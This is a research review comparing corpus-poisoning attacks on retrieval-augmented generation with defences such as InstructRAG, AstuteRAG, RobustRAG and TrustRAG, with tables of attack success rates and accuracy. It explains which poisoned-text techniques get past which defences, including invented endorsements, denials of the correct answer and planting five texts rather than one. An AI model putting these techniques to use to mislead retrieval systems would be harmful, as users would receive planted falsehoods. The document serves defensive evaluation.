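Both defences prompt the generator to question what it reads. In the original *InstructRAG* (2024), a model receives training questions with their correct answers and retrieved passages, and writes an explanation of how the passages lead to each answer. The generator then learns from these explanations, which are used as examples in its prompt or for fine-tuning.

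Studies of poisoning use a simpler version of InstructRAG. Zhurekbay and colleagues only add sceptical instructions to the prompt. In the RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues ask the generator to explain how the passages support its answer, and to answer from its own knowledge if they seem useless or harmful. Weak results for "InstructRAG" in these studies therefore don't show how well the trained version would do.

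*Astute RAG* (2024) presents its method as a remedy for poor search results, with no attacker in mind. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes three stages:

1. The generator writes passages from its parametric knowledge, choosing how many to write.
2. It combines them with the retrieved passages, with a label for the source of each. It looks for agreement and conflict, drops passages that seem unreliable, and can repeat this step.
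3. It answers from each group of passages and chooses the most reliable answer, considering the sources, how often the answer appears and its own confidence.

Counting how often an answer appears should help against one planted text, but it could favour the attacker who plants five.

### What got through

These are the average success rates over the three question sets, with GPT-4o-mini before the slash and GPT-5.2 after it:

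| Attack | No defence | Question paraphrasing | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 51% / 54% | 49% / 50% | 26% / 16% | 47% / 50% | 17% / 23% | 20% / 9% |
| AuthChain | 73% / 63% | 67% / 60% | 47% / 18% | 47% / 41% | 19% / 19% | 35% / 9% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 80% / 84% | 79% / 82% | 50% / 24% | 67% / 72% | 19% / 22% | 29% / 6% |
| PIA-direct | 87% / 94% | 87% / 96% | 30% / 18% | 77% / 79% | 19% / 21% | 13% / 8% |
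| DenialRAG | 85% / 69% | 76% / 60% | 48% / 22% | 49% / 41% | 17% / 20% | 33% / 8% |

Question paraphrasing barely affected CorruptRAG-AK. With GPT-5.2, the attack's success rate went from 82% to 79% on Natural Questions, from 91% to 94% on HotpotQA and from 80% to 74% on MS-MARCO. Across all five attacks and six generators, paraphrasing lowered the average success rate by 5 points on Natural Questions and 8 on MS-MARCO, and did not change it on HotpotQA. It reduced DenialRAG's success rate the most, by 12 points on Natural Questions and 15 on MS-MARCO.

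Under RobustRAG, in which the generator answers from each passage separately, all five attacks succeeded at similar rates. With GPT-5.2, CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded on 20% of Natural Questions, 33% of HotpotQA and 12% of MS-MARCO. The other attacks were within five points of those figures, although their success rates without a defence ranged from 40% to 99%. Similar rates would be expected if even the most persuasive text influences only one of the five separate answers.

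AstuteRAG did better still with GPT-5.2, leaving CorruptRAG-AK success rates of 4%, 7% and 8%. With GPT-5-mini, the rates were 66%, 77% and 52%. The averages for all six generators show how much the choice of model matters:

| Generator | CorruptRAG-AK, no defence | InstructRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 72% | 23% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 62% | 25% | 35% |
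| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 50% | 19% | 29% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 29% | 18% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 24% | 22% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 14% | 11% | 49% |

InstructRAG worked much better than AstuteRAG with GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash, while AstuteRAG was better with the other four models. An operator who chose between them using results for another model could easily choose the wrong one. RobustRAG's averages stayed between 11% and 25%.

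A low success rate may also hide a cost, because Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't test whether AstuteRAG makes GPT-5.2 reject genuine updates too.

### AuthChain's results against the same defences

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced AuthChain, an attack whose poisoned texts combine invented endorsements with an argument that connects all the people, places or events in the question. In the paper's tests, averaged over six generators, AuthChain succeeded on 78% of Natural Questions without a defence, 41% with InstructRAG and 29% with AstuteRAG. AstuteRAG's accuracy was 63% under attack and 81% without a planted text.

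The gap was wider on HotpotQA, where AuthChain still succeeded against AstuteRAG on 41% of questions and PoisonedRAG on only 16%. Accuracy under AuthChain fell from 77% to 53%. A text with supporting evidence therefore defeated AstuteRAG far more often than a plain false claim did.

Paraphrasing the question changed AuthChain's success rate by at most six points, and sometimes raised it. With GPT-4, the rate on HotpotQA rose from 86% to 91%. Putting related dialogue before the question was a more effective defence. With three rounds of dialogue, AuthChain's success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. The dialogue may have supplied facts that supported the correct answer.

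AuthChain's success rate also varies between studies. With GPT-4o on MS-MARCO, *One Shot Dominance* gives a rate of 84% without a defence, but Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 38%. Both studies used the Contriever retriever, k = 5 and string matching. Their results for similar 8-billion-parameter Llama models differ by no more than seven points, so the GPT-4o gap may come from different releases of that model.

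A newer defence did better against AuthChain. In *ShieldRAG*, from November 2026, the attack succeeded on 8% of HotpotQA questions with Mistral-Nemo-12B, and accuracy was 74%. With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 85% to 87% when all the planted texts came from one attack to 77% when they came from several.

### Taking the denial away

To find out why DenialRAG works, Zhurekbay and colleagues removed or changed one part of its text at a time and tested each version with four generators. Removing the denial of the correct answer lowered the average success rate from 79% to 59% on Natural Questions, from 77% to 64% on HotpotQA and from 70% to 52% on MS-MARCO. The average drop was 17.1 percentage points.

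Without the denial, the text worked about as well as PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions and seven points better on the other two datasets. When the text kept the correction but didn't name the correct answer, the attack was about 9 points less successful. Reducing the explanation to one sentence of denial lowered its success by only about 5 points, so the attacker doesn't need an elaborate explanation.

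These results suggest that a generator gives less weight to the correct answer after reading a reason to reject it. They don't show whether the denial acts on the other retrieved passages or on the model's parametric knowledge. Zhurekbay and colleagues favour parametric knowledge, and their test with different numbers of retrieved passages fits that view. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, DenialRAG succeeded 87% of the time when the poisoned text was the only passage, 89% with four clean passages added and 93% with nineteen. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 86%, 88% and 83%. The clean passages had almost no effect, though many of them may not have stated the answer.

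An experiment in *One Shot Dominance* comes closer to testing whether a poisoned text can neutralise correct passages. The questions were 118 that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. The poisoned documents were genuine ones with the correct answer replaced by a false one, either left plain or with invented endorsements and recent dates added. As the share of correct documents rose, the attack success rates were:

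| Generator | Poisoned text | 50% correct | 67% correct | 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 38% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | With endorsements | 72% | 52% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | Plain | 41% | 16% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | With endorsements | 55% | 40% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | With endorsements | 56% | 44% | 46% |

With GPT-4o, adding correct documents almost stopped the plain false claim from succeeding, but had much less effect on the claim with endorsements. When the share of correct documents rose from 50% to 75%, the odds of success fell by a factor of about 8.5 for the plain claim and only 1.5 for the endorsed one. The endorsed claim's higher initial success rate can't explain that difference, so the endorsements must also have made the correct documents less effective.

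The same thing may have happened when CorruptRAG remained effective despite five added correct passages. But endorsements and corrections are different claims, and nobody has repeated this experiment with a denial or an update.

The defender can use the technique too. *One Shot Dominance* describes rewriting 323 genuine supporting documents so that each connected all parts of the question. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80% to 88% when three-quarters of the documents were poisoned. The wording of added correct passages may therefore matter as well as their number.

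### One planted text or five

Judging by its retrieval scores, the RAG Security Bench planted five texts per question. Both it and *DenialRAG* give results for CorruptRAG-AK on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | ASR, one planted text (*DenialRAG*) | ASR, five planted texts (RAG Security Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 88% |
| Question paraphrasing | 81% | 83% |
| InstructRAG | 41% | 62% |
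| AstuteRAG | 20% | 69% |
| RobustRAG | 13% | 26% |
| TrustRAG | 66% | 4% |

TrustRAG did far better against five texts than against one, because its filter looks for groups of similar passages. AstuteRAG did far worse against five, as expected, since it gives weight to how often an answer appears. An operator who compared the two using only the benchmark would choose TrustRAG, but AstuteRAG would be the better choice if they expected a single planted text.

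The number of texts isn't the only difference. Both teams used Contriever and k = 5, but their experiments also differed in these ways:

- Zhurekbay and colleagues searched for the target answer as a string. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses.
- Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system could answer. The benchmark's system got some of its questions wrong even without an attack.
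- Zhurekbay and colleagues ranked passages by dot product, while the benchmark used cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues found that dot product was easier to exploit, particularly for attackers who know the retriever's parameters.
- The benchmark's prompt asked for a short answer without an explanation, and its results are averages of five runs.

The teams may also have run different versions of TrustRAG. In its developers' tests on Natural Questions, the full method lowered the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text to 9%, while the clustering step alone lowered it only to 50%. With the same generator, Llama-3.1-8B, Zhurekbay and colleagues measured a fall from 56% to 47%. Their results look more like those for clustering alone, so they may understate how well TrustRAG works when the generator also uses knowledge from its training.

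In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, TrustRAG lowered DenialRAG's success rate by 36 points but PoisonedRAG's by only 6. These results don't fit well with their suggestion that TrustRAG works poorly when a poisoned passage explains its conflict with known facts, because PoisonedRAG's passages include no such explanation.

### What the defences cost in accuracy

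*DenialRAG* reports no accuracy, but the RAG Security Bench does, and one failed attack in it shows the cost of each defence when the generator reads no poison. Phantom's texts never reached the top five on these question sets. The accuracy figures for Phantom are therefore close to a test without an attack:

| Question set | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
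| Natural Questions | 99% | 98% | 95% | 84% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 97% | 86% | 93% | 85% | 59% |
| MS-MARCO | 97% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 69% |

RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 points. Nearly all of the lost answers became "I don't know", probably because only one of the five passages supported the correct answer, so the generator found no answer in the other four. The comparison slightly favours the undefended system because Zhang and colleagues excluded questions to which it answered "I don't know".

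TrustRAG's losses were larger. Zhang and colleagues examined its logs and found that the filter often removed all five passages even when none was poisoned. The generator then had to answer from memory, which partly explains the 4% attack success rate.

Under attack, RobustRAG still gave far more correct answers than the undefended system. It raised accuracy from 4% to 46% when CorruptRAG-AK targeted Natural Questions, and another 28% of its responses contained neither the correct answer nor the target answer. Voting can't account for the correct answers, because almost every retrieved passage was poisoned. In RobustRAG's final step, the generator receives only the question and a list of keywords, which may let it use parametric knowledge.

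The two detectors in the benchmark made almost no difference on Natural Questions. CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded 89% of the time against either a perplexity filter or a filter that looks for embeddings of unusual length. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG worked better against attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer. They lowered one such attack's success rate from 87% to 0% and 1%, perhaps because the generator could supply an answer from memory.

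### Voting on an enriched corpus

The benchmark also tested RobustRAG on a corpus with added correct passages, though only against five planted texts. For the medium expansion, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five correct passages per question (c = 5). These are CorruptRAG-AK's success rates:

| Question set | Neither defence | RobustRAG alone | Added passages alone | Both | Poisoned texts among the five retrieved, with added passages |
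|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 88% | 26% | 50% | 8% | 2.0 |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 38% | 47% | 10% | 1.8 |
| MS-MARCO | 96% | 55% | 66% | 40% | 3.5 |

Combining the two defences worked better than using either alone, with accuracy of 72% on Natural Questions, 75% on HotpotQA and 50% on MS-MARCO. The last column helps to explain the difference between datasets. Poisoned texts filled about two of the five places on average on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which left room for a correct majority. On MS-MARCO, they usually filled most of the places.

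A single planted text could take only one of the five places, so the combination should work even better against it, but no one has published a test of this.

Adding correct passages didn't help TrustRAG in the same way. On the medium corpora, when the retriever returned no Phantom texts, the undefended system answered every question correctly. With TrustRAG, accuracy was 72% on Natural Questions, 57% on HotpotQA and 71% on MS-MARCO. The filter probably mistook the added passages for a group of planted ones.

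### Counting a rejected claim as a success

*DenialRAG* scores by string matching, so its success rates may include responses that mention the false claim only to reject it.

In one case Zou and colleagues found, GPT-4 said the target answer was true only in an alternate universe, and string matching still counted the attack as successful. Overall, they found few differences between string matching and human readers' judgements. Correction-style documents probably produce more, because they contain both answers and make the generator more likely to discuss the conflict.

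A scoring rule can also undercount successful attacks. *PURPOSE* (2026), a paper on poisoned texts that present false answers as updates, examines a stricter rule that counts an attack as successful only if the response contains the target answer and not the correct one. Under this rule, a hedged response with both answers counts as a failed attack. A response that endorses the target answer also counts as a failed attack if the correct answer happens to be part of the same phrase. The paper therefore uses a language model as the judge and labels responses that give both answers separately.

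Using a language model as the judge doesn't always solve the problem. Dekel and colleagues rescored their tests of sparse attention with a model judge, and the pattern of results stayed the same. But they still counted any response that included the attacker's answer, so the judge could recognise different wordings of that answer but didn't check whether the response endorsed it.

Dahal and Xiong did check for endorsement, and found that the choice of criterion can change which defence appears best. String matching may penalise InstructRAG in particular, because a sceptical response is more likely to name the false claim and explain what is wrong with it. AstuteRAG has the generator compare conflicting answers, so some of its high figures with GPT-5-mini could have the same cause.

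Some of the attacks that seemed to get past RobustRAG could also be false alarms, especially on HotpotQA, where the remaining attack success rates were highest. Dahal and Xiong found false alarms on HotpotQA even with no poison in the corpus, and *DenialRAG* gives no comparable figure. But string matching alone doesn't explain *DenialRAG*'s main findings, because CorruptRAG-AK had a high success rate with GPT-4o-mini both in its tests and in the RAG Security Bench, which used a model judge.

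### Knowing the answer and using it

AstuteRAG can only help if the generator can produce the correct answer from memory and gives that answer despite the poisoned text. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured the two separately. They converted multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects into short reference articles, used Claude 3 Haiku to corrupt the articles in various ways, and tested five generators on 700 questions.

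In one kind of corruption, an article gives a plausible wrong answer but otherwise stays the same. In another, it asserts a wrong answer so as to contradict what the generator knows. The mixed condition draws on all the articles together, and about 79% of the passages retrieved there are corrupted. The table gives accuracy:

| Generator | No retrieval | Correct articles | Wrong answer substituted | Direct contradiction | Mixed |
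|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99% | 52% | 51% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 75% | 89% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 100% | 50% | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 100% | 30% | 42% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 99% | 27% | 32% | 75% |

Qwen3-32B could answer more of the questions from its own knowledge than Claude Opus 4.6, but it followed the false articles far more often. Prior knowledge alone therefore doesn't predict resistance to false articles. This could be why AstuteRAG worked so differently with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, although Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't measure either model's prior knowledge.

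The experiment resembles a single-document attack in that the generator receives one relevant but false passage, and nothing else in the prompt directly contradicts it. Each question has only one article for each kind and severity of corruption, so the other four retrieved passages must concern other questions.

Most generators resisted direct contradictions better than quiet substitutions. The gap was 14 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15 for DeepSeek R1. Stronger models showed a similar pattern with DenialRAG and CorruptRAG, resisting an explicit denial more often than a claimed update.

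Yang and colleagues tested no attacker-optimised texts or defences, and the models had probably seen many of the questions in training. Two of the five generators come from the company that makes Claude 3 Haiku, which may have affected their results. The generator made a large difference in the RAG Security Bench too, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was markedly more resistant than the other nine models tested, especially to attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer.

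Attackers can also combine claims that *DenialRAG* tested separately, as *ToxicRAG* (September 2026) does by adding invented authorities to a claimed update. Asking for 25 authorities instead of 5 barely changed the success rate. *ToxicRAG* didn't test defences, so it isn't known whether this combination would weaken AstuteRAG as much as AuthChain did. The extra detail should matter less against RobustRAG, because one text would still affect only one of the separate answers.
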